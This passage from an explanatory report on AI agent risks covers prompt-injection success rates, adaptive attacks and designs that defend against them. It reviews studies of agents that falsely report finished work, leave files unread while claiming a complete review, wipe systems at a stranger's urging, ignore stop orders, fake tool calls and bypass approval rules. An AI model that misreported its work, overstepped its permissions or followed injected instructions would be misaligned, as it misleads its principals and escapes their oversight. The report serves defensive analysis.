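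| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | OpenAI's indirect tests | Average success rate | 3.77% |

VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 from the system cards, or safety documents, that Anthropic publishes with its models. The figures for Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The security firm Gray Swan built the general test. TechRepublic reported the last figure in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* and noted that it is not the probability of a breach in real use.

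Anthropic's more recent models seem to have kept or extended these gains. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, but adds that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, October 2026) reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5. This is useful because firms often have a cheap subagent read outside documents, so the cheap model is the first to read any hidden instructions.

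The setting an agent works in can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment, but the table shows that it was much easier to attack when it used a graphical interface. A firm should look for the test result that matches what its agent does, and run its own test if the developer hasn't published one.

### Repeated attempts and attackers who adapt

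If every attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.822⁸ ≈ 0.79) and would be practically certain to succeed well before the 200th. The measured rate after 200 attempts was only about 79%, so the attempts were far from independent. Attacks probably succeeded early in some situations and failed every time in others.

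The rate for one attempt matters to an operator when the attacker gets only one chance, such as a comment on a page the agent visits once. Fraudsters can email an invoice agent every day, so the firm using it should look at the rate after many attempts. Safeguards were also less effective against a persistent attacker, lowering the 200-attempt rate only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

An attacker can also get many attempts at once. If 10,000 agents read a web page and an injection on it works 0.5% of the time, the attacker can expect to hijack about 50 of them. The operator of any one agent would still see a rate of 0.5%.

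No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 scenarios, which is an excellent result. By the rule of three, the true success rate on similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%. The result is weaker evidence about attacks that nobody had thought of when Anthropic built the test.

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes a test in which an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and could learn from its failures. Its attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the browser extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The original safeguards hardly helped, which a test of only the complete system would not have shown.

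The figures for Opus 4.8 (31.5%) and the older Opus 4.5 come from different tests, and Anthropic had probably made the attacks harder in the later one, so they don't show that Opus 4.8 was four times as easy to hijack. Only comparing models on the same attacks in the same test can show whether they are improving. VentureBeat reports that within the later test, the rate without safeguards fell from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

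The best evidence on adaptive attackers is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They tested twelve published defences against injections and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but when the attacks were designed with each defence in mind, most failed more than 90% of the time. The original tests had used fixed attacks, which mainly show whether a defence stops what its designers expected. The result predates current models, so it doesn't show that their safeguards would fail as badly, but a low attack success rate is much stronger evidence if the attacker knew about the defence and had time to work on it.

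### Whether the problem is structural

Shapira and colleagues regard prompt injection as a structural feature of language models, because instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of text. OpenAI seems close to this view. According to The Decoder, it conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

Anthropic is more hopeful. When it released Opus 4.5, it called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" but said it was aiming for agents that can handle high-value tasks without significant prompt injection risk. After the release of Opus 5, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, said he was most excited that it was "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

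Part of this disagreement is about what would count as a solution. No developer has guaranteed that a language model will never follow instructions in outside text, and training only makes it do so less often. Someone who wants a usable product therefore regards the 0.5% as success, while someone who wants a guarantee can cite it as evidence that the problem is unsolved.

The fall in attack success rates is strong evidence against the most pessimistic version of the structural view, in which training can't help much. But it doesn't show that the remaining failures will disappear, since attackers will look for whatever training missed. Developers also produced most of these figures by testing their own models.

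An acceptable attack success rate depends on how much damage a successful attack would do. Suppose an agent receives 100 malicious emails, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a £20,000 payment. The expected loss is £10,000, more than a small firm would accept for slightly faster invoice processing. If the agent could only draft replies for a person to send, the same rate would produce an average of one bad draft per 200 malicious emails.

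The structural view seems right about models but too pessimistic about agents, because an agent also includes software that can block the model's actions. Two proposals from 2025 rely on that software, and neither requires the model to resist every injection.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published its *Agents Rule of Two* in October 2025 as advice for developers to follow until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

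- It processes input that an outsider could have written.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check on its actions.

The invoice agent has all three properties, since it reads suppliers' emails, has access to the firm's bank account and makes payments. The firm could remove the first by letting the agent pay only invoices that an employee has typed in, or the third by having the agent prepare payments for the manager to release. The second option keeps most of the agent's usefulness, because reading and preparing forty invoices takes longer than approving them.

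Meta illustrated the rule with examples but did not measure how many useful tasks it would prevent or how many attacks it would stop. One predictable drawback is that any job that needs all three properties will produce requests for approval, and participants in Yan's experiment often granted approval too readily.

Two properties can also be enough to do damage. Willison objected that an agent that reads outside text and can change things may cause harm even without access to private data. Ash, for example, needed no secrets to remove people from a Discord server. And the rule doesn't address failures without an attacker, such as when an agent deleted PocketOS's database without any known injection.

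Long-term memory creates another gap in Meta's rule, which applies to only one session. Notes that an outsider influenced stay in memory for later sessions, as Ash's link to the constitution did. Operators should therefore treat notes in memory as outside input unless they know where each one came from.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, separates the model that decides what to do from the text that might mislead it. They describe it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). For the invoice agent it would work like this:

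1. A planning model sees only the manager's request. It writes a short program that finds the invoices, extracts the supplier, amount and account number from each, and makes the payments.
2. A reading model extracts those details from the emails and PDFs. It has no tools, so it can't pay anyone, whatever a PDF tells it.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may see it.
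4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against rules that someone wrote in advance. It can refuse the call or ask the manager.

A hidden instruction in a PDF can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finishes writing the program before anything opens the PDF. Like the tokens in Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem, the labels tie each action to the authority behind it.

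Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs such as handling email, bank payments and travel bookings. Kumar and colleagues report that AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, so each task would cost roughly three times as much.

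That trade-off seems reasonable for payments, though probably not for sorting newsletters. The test also favors the design, because its tasks mostly let the planning model work out the steps in advance. But a principal may say "do whatever Anna's email asks", and a planner that never reads the email can't plan for that. An agent investigating a software fault has a similar difficulty, because its next step depends on what it has just found.

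The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the truth of what it reads. A malicious document can still make the reading model produce a false summary, and a person may act on it. CaMeL also depends on rules that someone has to write, and if they are too strict, the manager will get too many questions.

Without a rule about account numbers, CaMeL would follow the manager's program and pay the £1,400 on the forged invoice to the fraudster. A rule that account numbers must come from the firm's supplier list would block the payment, because the label would show that this number came from an email. But the amount always has to come from the invoice. If a fraudster changed a genuine bill from £1,400 to £1,900, the label and the account would both be correct, and the payment would go through unless somebody compared the bill with the order.

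## Checking an agent's reports of its work and whether it stops

A principal who wasn't watching usually learns what an agent did from a message the agent wrote. A reader can check a chatbot's factual claim before acting on it, but when an agent falsely reports that it has issued a refund, the customer stops asking for the money and the shop closes the complaint. The agent may also record for its next run that the job is finished. Shapira and colleagues describe this as a false record of system state, on which people and software may base later decisions.

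### The secret that stayed in the mailbox

In the first case of *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher with no authority over the agent Ash asked it to keep a secret, a made-up password sent by email. Ash agreed, within limits, and said it would reply only by email. But it also posted the reply in a public Discord channel, which revealed that a secret existed.

The researcher then asked Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails and offered weaker solutions, but the researcher kept pressing. Ash found that it could reset its whole local email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option. It asked twice for approval, and the researcher gave it both times. Ash wiped the setup, lost access to its mail and reported that the secret was gone.

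The email was still on the mail provider's server, and Ash's owner, Chris, saw it there through the provider's website. Chris had to reinstall the email software by hand. The next day Ash published an account of the episode on Moltbook, with the claim "Nuclear options work".

Ash correctly reported that the reset had happened, but wrongly inferred that wiping a program on one machine had removed a message from a server elsewhere. Ash asked for confirmation twice, which is a good habit, but it asked the stranger instead of Chris, whose agent was about to lose its email. Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash could simply have suggested changing the password.

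### How often reports are false

The best figure for how often agents misreport ordinary work comes from Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the agents' own records. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went further than the records could support. A single such claim was enough to count a report, so the share of individual claims with these faults is probably much lower.

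In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69% overstated success. One agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every command that began with a comment, and all of them did. Sorting out a disputed report took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the time the user spent reading and typing.

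Inaccurate reporting is also one of the common problems that developers raised in the sessions studied for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026).

Long, tedious jobs seem to produce many more misleading reports. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as a billing service's code or a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection fitted into the models' context, and the researchers counted a file as read if a single line unique to it had reached the agent. Agents still left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%).

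The agent claimed a complete review in 409 of those 774 runs, didn't mention the gap in another 213, and admitted it in only 152. Of all runs in which the agent admitted no gap, 63% were incomplete. Grok-4.6 made explicit false claims in only 8 of 100 runs but left the gap unmentioned in 54, so a test that counted only explicit false claims would have made it look far more honest than it was.

Agents that skipped files missed more of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted. Those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, and those that admitted a gap missed 77%, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. When an agent admitted a gap, its readers at least knew to look again.

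The researchers designed the five scenarios behind these rates to be demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore shouldn't be applied to an agent that reads one invoice at a time, though they are more relevant to one that checks a year of invoices for duplicates.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of finished work. If the grader sees only a convincing summary, a model that falsely claims to have read forty files gets the same reward as one that read them. They did not test this, but OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its earlier model o3, and reported reducing such claims by rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs, so rewarding admissions has not been enough for this kind of task.

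### When someone else can see the result

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer service, where a database records whether the agent changed the booking or issued the refund. In airline and retail tasks, agents claimed success in nearly half of the failed runs. If they also reported success in every successful run, about 12% of their success claims were false.

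The equivalent figure was 0.4% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the result, such as whether a phone was working again. This is a promising sign that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result. Advani is rightly cautious about it, because only one set of tasks worked this way and it also differed from the others in other respects.

A firm might instead have a second model read the trajectory and decide whether the work was done. Advani tested such judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and scored them on how often they found a random false success more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%, and no judge scored above 65%. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. Simple word-counting software trained on labelled examples scored about 83%, but it did much worse when Advani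 moved it from airline to retail conversations.

Advani also reports that this software found 72% of false successes when it flagged a tenth of the conversations, compared with 13% for the best judge. That comparison is unfair to the judge. The published figures imply that about half of the judge's test set was false successes, so flagging a tenth of the set could have found at most about a fifth of them. The first comparison doesn't have this flaw.

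Newer models may be much better at checking an agent's claims against the record of its work. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that looks for the record supporting each claim in a report. It scored 93% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, while the same model scored about 80% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. A cheap model is still a risky choice. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged claims against logs and accepted 37 of the 63 that a person had found unsupported.

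Even a perfect reader of an agent's log can't verify from the log alone what happened outside it. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent running Gemini 3.1 Pro that submitted a product return and received a success message that the researchers had forged. The agent declared the task finished without opening the order page. Its report matched its log even though the return did not exist.

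### What a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared reports with logs in 5,851 real coding sessions and found that the reports mentioned about one in eleven actions. Any summary has to leave things out, but letting the agent choose what to include is a problem. Reports covered no more of the work in sessions where the developer later had to correct something than in other sessions. The further an agent departed from its original plan, the more closely its report resembled that plan, although that is when a reader most needs to know what the agent did instead.

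In the same logs, only 1,148 of 355,942 actions (0.3%) looked irreversible, such as deleting a folder and its contents, or about one for every five sessions. A harness could easily improve reports by listing these actions at the top of each one without asking the model, and the list would usually be empty.

### Work that doesn't end

An agent can also report success while something it started is still running. Shapira and colleagues tried four times to trap their agents in a loop. The first attempt failed. Ash, one of the agents, was told to watch its files until nothing changed, and it stopped after waiting about three minutes.

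For the second, a researcher asked Ash to keep writing the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that file. Ash started two background programs on the owner's machine and announced "Setup Complete!" Neither program had a stopping condition, so a short chat request had put a permanent load on the machine.

In the third attempt, Ash and another agent, Flux, exchanged information on Discord. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code to compare it with the other's. It realized its mistake and ended the conversation after about six minutes.

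In the fourth, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with a thought and a further question. Shapira and colleagues first reported that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Their revised account corrects the duration to about an hour, after which the agents shut down their own scheduled relay jobs. The correction makes the case much less alarming, because of the three loops between agents and files that did start, two were conversations, and both ended without a person intervening. The background programs are more worrying because they had no stopping condition.

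In a related case that used up storage, a researcher asked Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations, and each agent created a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB, and the email server stopped working after the tenth. The agents contributed to the problem by accepting an open-ended storage job from a stranger and never telling their owner. The server failure itself is little evidence about how agents fail, because anyone can fill a small mailbox with large attachments.

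Some agents keep going after they have succeeded. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical environments, InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but failed to report this in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro had this problem in only four episodes, so not all models share it.

Runaway loops can also come from the harness. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops with no effective limit, in 47 projects (0.7%). In one loop, the program prompts a model for a plan and retries whenever it can't parse the answer, with no limit on attempts. These are flaws in code, not observed failures. The search also couldn't detect loops that arise only from messages between agents, like the relay between Ash and Flux, so 0.7% is not an estimate of how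 many agents can get stuck in runaway loops.

The cost can be serious for a small firm. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) warns that routine tasks can run up large bills when an agent repeatedly processes big files without a cap. It also cites an experiment in which malicious skills made agents retry failed steps and use six to nine times the normal number of tokens.

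### Acting beyond what they can judge

Shapira and colleagues explain these cases by a gap between what the agents could do and what they understood. They use a scale from Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*:

| Level | What the system does | Mirsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Follows a fixed sequence | A factory arm that carries on when a part is missing |
| L1 | Supports what a person is doing | A grammar checker that suggests corrections |
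| L2 | Completes well-defined parts of a job alone | A robot vacuum that needs help with a new obstacle |
| L3 | Works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand back control | A surgical robot that calls the surgeon when there is unexpected bleeding |
| L4 | Works alone all the time within set limits, and people can override it | A warehouse robot in a fenced building |
| L5 | Works alone in all conditions | A system that runs a farm's planting, irrigation and harvest |

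In their view, OpenClaw agents take L4 actions, such as installing software and rewriting their own instructions, with only an L2 level of understanding. An L3 system would have recognised that its owner should decide whether to wipe an email setup.

The diagnosis fits what happened, but "understanding" may be the wrong word for what was missing. When the researcher asked Ash what would happen with ten monitored files instead of one, it correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be "Hard to manage/kill later". It then left the two existing programs running and offered to build a larger version. Ash also correctly explained Flux's confusion about its twin but did not step in. It could judge the problem when asked, but it did not raise it with its owner or act on its own answer.

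If agents can't judge such things at all, only a better model will help. But if they can and don't, the harness can make them stop at the right moment, for example by requiring the owner's approval for anything that will keep running after the task ends. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow from capability. An owner can therefore keep a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy, and should until the agent has shown that it hands back control when it ought to.

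### Checking the result

The check that would have exposed Ash's false report took Chris one visit to a website. The same approach works for most claims, provided the evidence comes from somewhere the agent can't write:

| The agent's claim | Evidence to look for | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| "I deleted the email" | A search of the mailbox on the provider's website | The email program no longer shows it |
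| "I submitted the return" | The order's status, loaded again afterwards | The success message |
| "I reviewed all forty files" | The harness's log of what it opened | A list of files in the report |
| "I fixed the fault" | The original steps, repeated by someone else | The agent changed the code |
| "I paid the invoice" | The bank statement, with the payee's account number | The payment tool's reply |

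The log itself needs protection from the agent. Smyth and colleagues cite a METR investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while being tested. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked tool calls. An office agent is unlikely to go that far, but keeping its log on a machine it can't reach takes little effort.

Nobody has time to verify every claim. For the invoice agent, software could compare the bank statement with the agent's report each evening and alert the manager to any difference, including payments the report doesn't mention. This would catch a reported payment that never happened, but not the £1,400 sent to the fraudster, because that payment did go to the account the agent named.

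### Setting limits and testing the stop order

Limits work only if they cover the whole run. Suppose an orchestrator may take 20 turns and start five subagents on each turn, and each subagent may also take 20 turns. Each agent's limit is sensible, but the subagents can take 2,000 turns in total. Hou and colleagues found the same weakness in real code, where a limit on an inner step did not stop the loop around it. The harness should therefore count time and money across the whole run, including retries and subagents.

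A firm can set these limits from its own records. If the invoice agent normally finishes in ten minutes and costs 50p, a cap of 30 minutes and £2 would rarely interrupt normal work. Background programs need a separate rule because they use no tokens and may not appear in the bill. The simplest rule is to give each program an expiry time when it starts and have the harness end it at that time unless the owner renews it.

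A run that hits a limit may end before the agent can write a report. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of agents that control robots, counts missing reports separately from wrong ones. When a report is missing, the harness should send the principal its own list of completed actions, since the principal would otherwise have no account of a half-finished job.

Stop orders should be tested separately. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting emails after three orders to stop. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it could not stop itself. The orders and announcements were only text, which a model might or might not act on. A reliable stop order goes to the harness, which cuts off the model's tools regardless of what the model generates next.

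To test whether an agent stops when told to, the manager can give a copy of it a long, harmless job that includes a subagent, a background program and a scheduled task, and then use a phone to order the copy to stop. The conversation should be long enough to trigger compaction, as Yue's real inbox may have done. The manager should count the actions the copy takes after the order, then look for anything still running. With OpenClaw, the manager should wait at least half an hour, because the next routine prompt may restart the work.

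Stopping an agent should also be easy to reverse. Before the planned loop experiments in the *Agents of Chaos* trial, an owner saw two agents answering each other, panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. Pausing Flux instead would have preserved it and given the owner time to read the log.

The invoice agent is riskiest to stop after it has sent a payment but before it has recorded it, because it may pay again when restarted. Before restarting it, the manager should check the bank statement and correct the agent's notes to match.

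## Sorting failures into categories and deciding which matter most

Someone who has checked an agent for all these problems may end up with dozens of failures and time to fix only a few. Sorting the failures into categories makes it possible to count them, but the right categories depend on the question being asked. Users want to know how the agent's behavior differed from what they expected, and developers want to know which part of the system broke down. A security team looks for what an attacker could exploit, while a designer may want to know whether anyone could have stopped the agent. Researchers have published taxonomies, or sets of categories, for each of these purposes, and the same incident can get a different label in each.

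### What users complain about

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of agent failures called MANDATE from 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They counted a failure whenever an agent carried out a task in a way its user had not expected, even if the task succeeded. They left out service outages and cases where the agent wasn't capable enough.

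The team drafted its first categories from 120 posts, then had GPT-5.1 search larger samples for failures that fitted none of them. This added six categories, and the team stopped when a further search found nothing new. GPT-5.1 then labelled the whole collection and found failures in 4,367 posts. Some posts described several, which gave 6,623 instances in 23 categories and seven groups:

| Group | Share of instances | Main categories |
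|---|---:|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%), using far more than the task needs (9.1%), stopping too early (4.5%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Breaking an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the agreed plan (11.5%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Giving a false account of its own actions (10.3%) |
| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Doing work outside the task (7.5%), taking a serious step without asking (4.2%) |
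| Social norms | 6.8% | Sounding too certain (3.6%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | A single category |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | A single category, such as skipping failing tests to make them "pass" |

Only 2.7% of the posts described a failure, but this is not a failure rate, because many posts don't describe a task. The shares also depend on who posts. The ClaudeAI community supplied 1,989 of the 4,367 posts, and people who run small models on their own machines complained more about agents that never finish. Mittal and colleagues used Reddit to find as many kinds of failure as possible and warn against treating the shares as estimates of prevalence.

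In a check of 95 posts, 95% of the classifier's labels were correct on average across the categories, but it found only 66% of the failures that people found. The true share may be lower, because the classifier had already flagged a failure in 70 of the posts and the researchers picked only 25 at random. At a rate of 2.7%, 25 random posts would contain fewer than one failure on average, so the check gives very little information about posts where the classifier missed every failure.

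Over the eighteen months, adherence failures fell from 31.4% of instances to 20.7%, while the share for termination and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions, so users gave them longer tasks with more room for waste. This is plausible, but because the shares add up to 100%, the share of complaints about endless runs would also rise if their number stayed the same and only other complaints declined.

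### What users remember, and what worries them

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 frequent users of agents, nearly half of them software engineers, to find out how common these failures are. Each participant first described a time an agent had failed to meet their expectations. They then read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories and said whether the same thing had happened to them, how serious it was and how easy it would be to notice.

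The failures people recalled were a poor guide to the ones they had experienced. Only 36 of the 73 people described a specific delegation failure, and their stories covered 14 categories. Once people read the scenarios, every category was familiar to someone. For example, 13 of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. The rank correlation between how often people recalled each category and how often they had experienced it was −0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. This is partly because each person told only one story, presumably a memorable one. The correlation between how common each category was on Reddit and how often people had experienced it was also close to zero, at 0.03.

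Participants generally expected more severe failures to be harder to notice. Across the 23 categories, the correlation between average severity and noticeability was −0.61. Getting around a security control scored 4.24 out of 5 for severity, compared with 1.83 for an agent being wrong about which tools it had. Getting around a security control and taking serious steps without asking were among the failures that participants considered both severe and hard to notice.

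These were expectations, and nobody tested whether people would notice the failures. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible did. Some of the correlation may therefore come from unfamiliarity, if failures that few people have experienced seem both more severe and harder to notice. People also can't report failures they didn't notice. Only one of 14 participants had seen an agent expose information, which might mean that leaks are rare or that they usually go unnoticed. With so few participants, the share of similar users who have seen a leak could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

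Researchers have paid less attention to the failures that users meet most often. Mittal and colleagues searched for benchmarks, survey papers, workshops and other signs of an established research field on each category of failure, and found 214 such signs. The correlation between a field's maturity and the share of participants who had experienced the failure was −0.46. Of the 17 people asked about agents that keep running without making progress, 11 had experienced it, yet the search found only three papers on preventing it, none of them about agents working for a user. The search surely missed some work, and Mittal and colleagues agree that a serious leak deserves attention even if few people have seen one. But a firm whose agent keeps getting stuck will probably have to write its own tests.

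### Why 0.6% can still matter

Of the 6,623 instances, 42 (0.6%) were unsanctioned delegation, in which an agent starts subagents that the user didn't want or gives subagents more access than the user allowed. This small share may not mean that unsanctioned delegation is rare.

However, the figure is a share of complaints, and most tasks may not involve subagents. Suppose people give agents 10,000 tasks, of which 200 involve subagents, and in 50 of those the subagents get too much access. If users notice and report six of the 50, along with 994 failures of other kinds, unsanctioned delegation makes up 0.6% of the reports, even though it happened in a quarter of the tasks where it could.

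Users are also likely to notice unwanted subagents, the less dangerous kind of failure, because they show up on the bill. In Mittal and colleagues' scenario, the subagents used up a large part of someone's allowance on a small programming task. Excess access has no visible effect until a subagent uses it. If the subagent then deletes a file, the user will probably complain about the deletion, and whoever classifies the complaint may file it under acting without asking rather than delegation. In the simulation by Ma and colleagues, restricted information reached the wrong person in 78% of runs although every agent had used only its own permissions, and a user would have had nothing unusual to report. The survey's participants also placed unsanctioned delegation among the severe failures that are hard to notice.

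### Breakdowns between agents

MANDATE describes an agent's conduct from the outside. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, a set of 14 failure modes for developers who need to find where in a run their team of agents went wrong. The researchers derived the modes from a close reading of 150 trajectories, and their full collection contains 1,642 from seven multi-agent systems. Problems in the system's design, such as agents repeating steps or losing the conversation history, made up 44.2% of the failures. Misalignment between agents, such as one ignoring what another said, made up 32.3%, and poor checking of the work made up 23.5%.

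In one of the company simulations by Yu and colleagues, a specialist asked for the text of an article, and the first agent ended its run without replying. This fits two MAST failure modes, ignoring another agent's input and stopping too early. The first mode suggests a problem with how the agents exchange messages and the second a problem with how a run ends, so a developer should check both.

The shares come from older models, and Cemri and colleagues don't claim to cover every failure. In the systems they studied, agents also shared an orchestrator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with failures among agents that have separate principals and private information. Three MAST modes, including loss of the conversation history, disappear because there is no shared process, and some others change meaning. Within a team, for example, withholding information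 is a failure, but a buyer's agent fails if it tells the seller's agent the most its principal would pay.

Comparing MAST results between systems also takes care. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult a stronger model, points out that several failure modes can occur only when agents communicate. An agent working alone can't ignore another agent's input, for example, but that doesn't make it more reliable. The study applied MAST only to failed runs, which is reasonable for finding out why tasks fail, but a firm that did the same would miss every run in which the agent finished the task and also took an unauthorized action.

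### Security weaknesses

OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software weaknesses, published a list of ten for agents in December 2025, with contributions from hundreds of experts. Kumar and colleagues applied it to their incident registry and wrote down the minimum evidence for each category, which in shortened form is:

| Category | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | An attacker's instructions or content redirect the agent's aims, decisions or actions |
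| 2. Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its granted privileges |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Abuse of credentials, identity, delegation or inherited privileges |
| 4. Supply chain | A hostile or altered skill, package, model or other component |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Code runs where it should have been impossible |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored material affects later reasoning or actions |
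| 7. Insecure communication between agents | Someone forges, intercepts or alters a message between agents |
| 8. Cascading failures | A fault spreads to other agents, sessions or workflows |
| 9. Exploitation of human trust | A person relies on wrong or deceptive output and takes the harmful step |
| 10. Rogue agents | An agent acts harmfully or deceptively in ways nobody intended |

The forged invoice would fall under goal hijack, because the rule covers misleading content as well as hidden commands. Most incidents fit several categories. Kumar and colleagues assigned 964 codes to 451 records, an average of 2.14 each, so adding up the codes would count many incidents more than once. They use the list as an index for finding similar cases and say it is not a severity score.

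Microsoft's taxonomy is for people who want to anticipate attacks. The first version drew on the company's attacks on its own agents and on consultation with experts, according to *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). After another year of such attacks, *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories. One is inter-agent trust escalation, in which a compromised agent claims a false identity or permissions and the orchestrator doesn't check them. Microsoft compares this to the confused deputy problem. Another is the disclosure of an agent's tools and internal rules, which Microsoft's testers often got just by asking and which attackers can use to plan their next step.

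These testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. They wore people down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Microsoft recommends that software write the approval request from the actual tool calls, so that the agent can't misdescribe its own action. The company gives no counts, only phrases such as "very high frequency", so nobody can compare its findings with rates from other studies. Microsoft describes the taxonomy as a tool for working out what could go wrong in a particular system and whether anything would detect or prevent it.

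### What people could see, stop or undo

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents, selected from 3,754 records in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, into twelve overlapping failure modes across three stages. The first stage is the interaction itself, where an agent may cross a boundary (261 incidents) or leave people unable to tell where information came from (224). The second begins once something has gone wrong and includes unnoticed errors and stop orders that don't work. The third covers changes over time, such as permissions that outlast their purpose. In one of these cases, a coding agent at Amazon inherited an engineer's access and bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours.

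All twelve modes occurred both when people were involved at every step and when the agent led the work. Wang and colleagues conclude that the form a failure takes depends heavily on the agent's setup. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If Operator had been able to report prices but not buy anything, the same misunderstanding would have produced only a list.

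The taxonomy is most useful for designing controls, but 453 of the 695 incidents occurred at low autonomy, many of them involving chatbots or voice assistants. Its categories may be too coarse for agents that work alone for hours. In a random sample of 280 records outside the selection, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the selection missed about 230 incidents. All 23 fitted the existing modes, but by the rule of three, up to about 13% of the missing incidents could need a new one.

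### Whether two people would choose the same label

Counts of labels mean little if another person would have labelled the same cases differently. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction matters most for rare labels. Suppose two people each apply a label to 5% of cases and agree on 95% of all cases. They would agree on 90.5% by chance, because both usually leave the label off. Kappa is then only 0.47, even though raw agreement is high.

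| Taxonomy | What people labelled | Kappa |
|---|---|---:|
| MANDATE | 95 posts | 0.71 on average |
| MAST | 15 trajectories, after rounds of discussion | 0.88 |
| Wang and colleagues' modes | 139 incidents | 0.74 to 0.93 per mode |
| OWASP codes in the registry | All 487 records, but the second person could see the first's labels | None reported |

MAST's higher agreement figure comes from very few cases and from people who had already discussed their disagreements, so it doesn't show that MAST's categories are clearer than MANDATE's. The coders for MANDATE and for Wang and colleagues' modes had also helped write those taxonomies. A firm's own staff would probably agree with each other less often.

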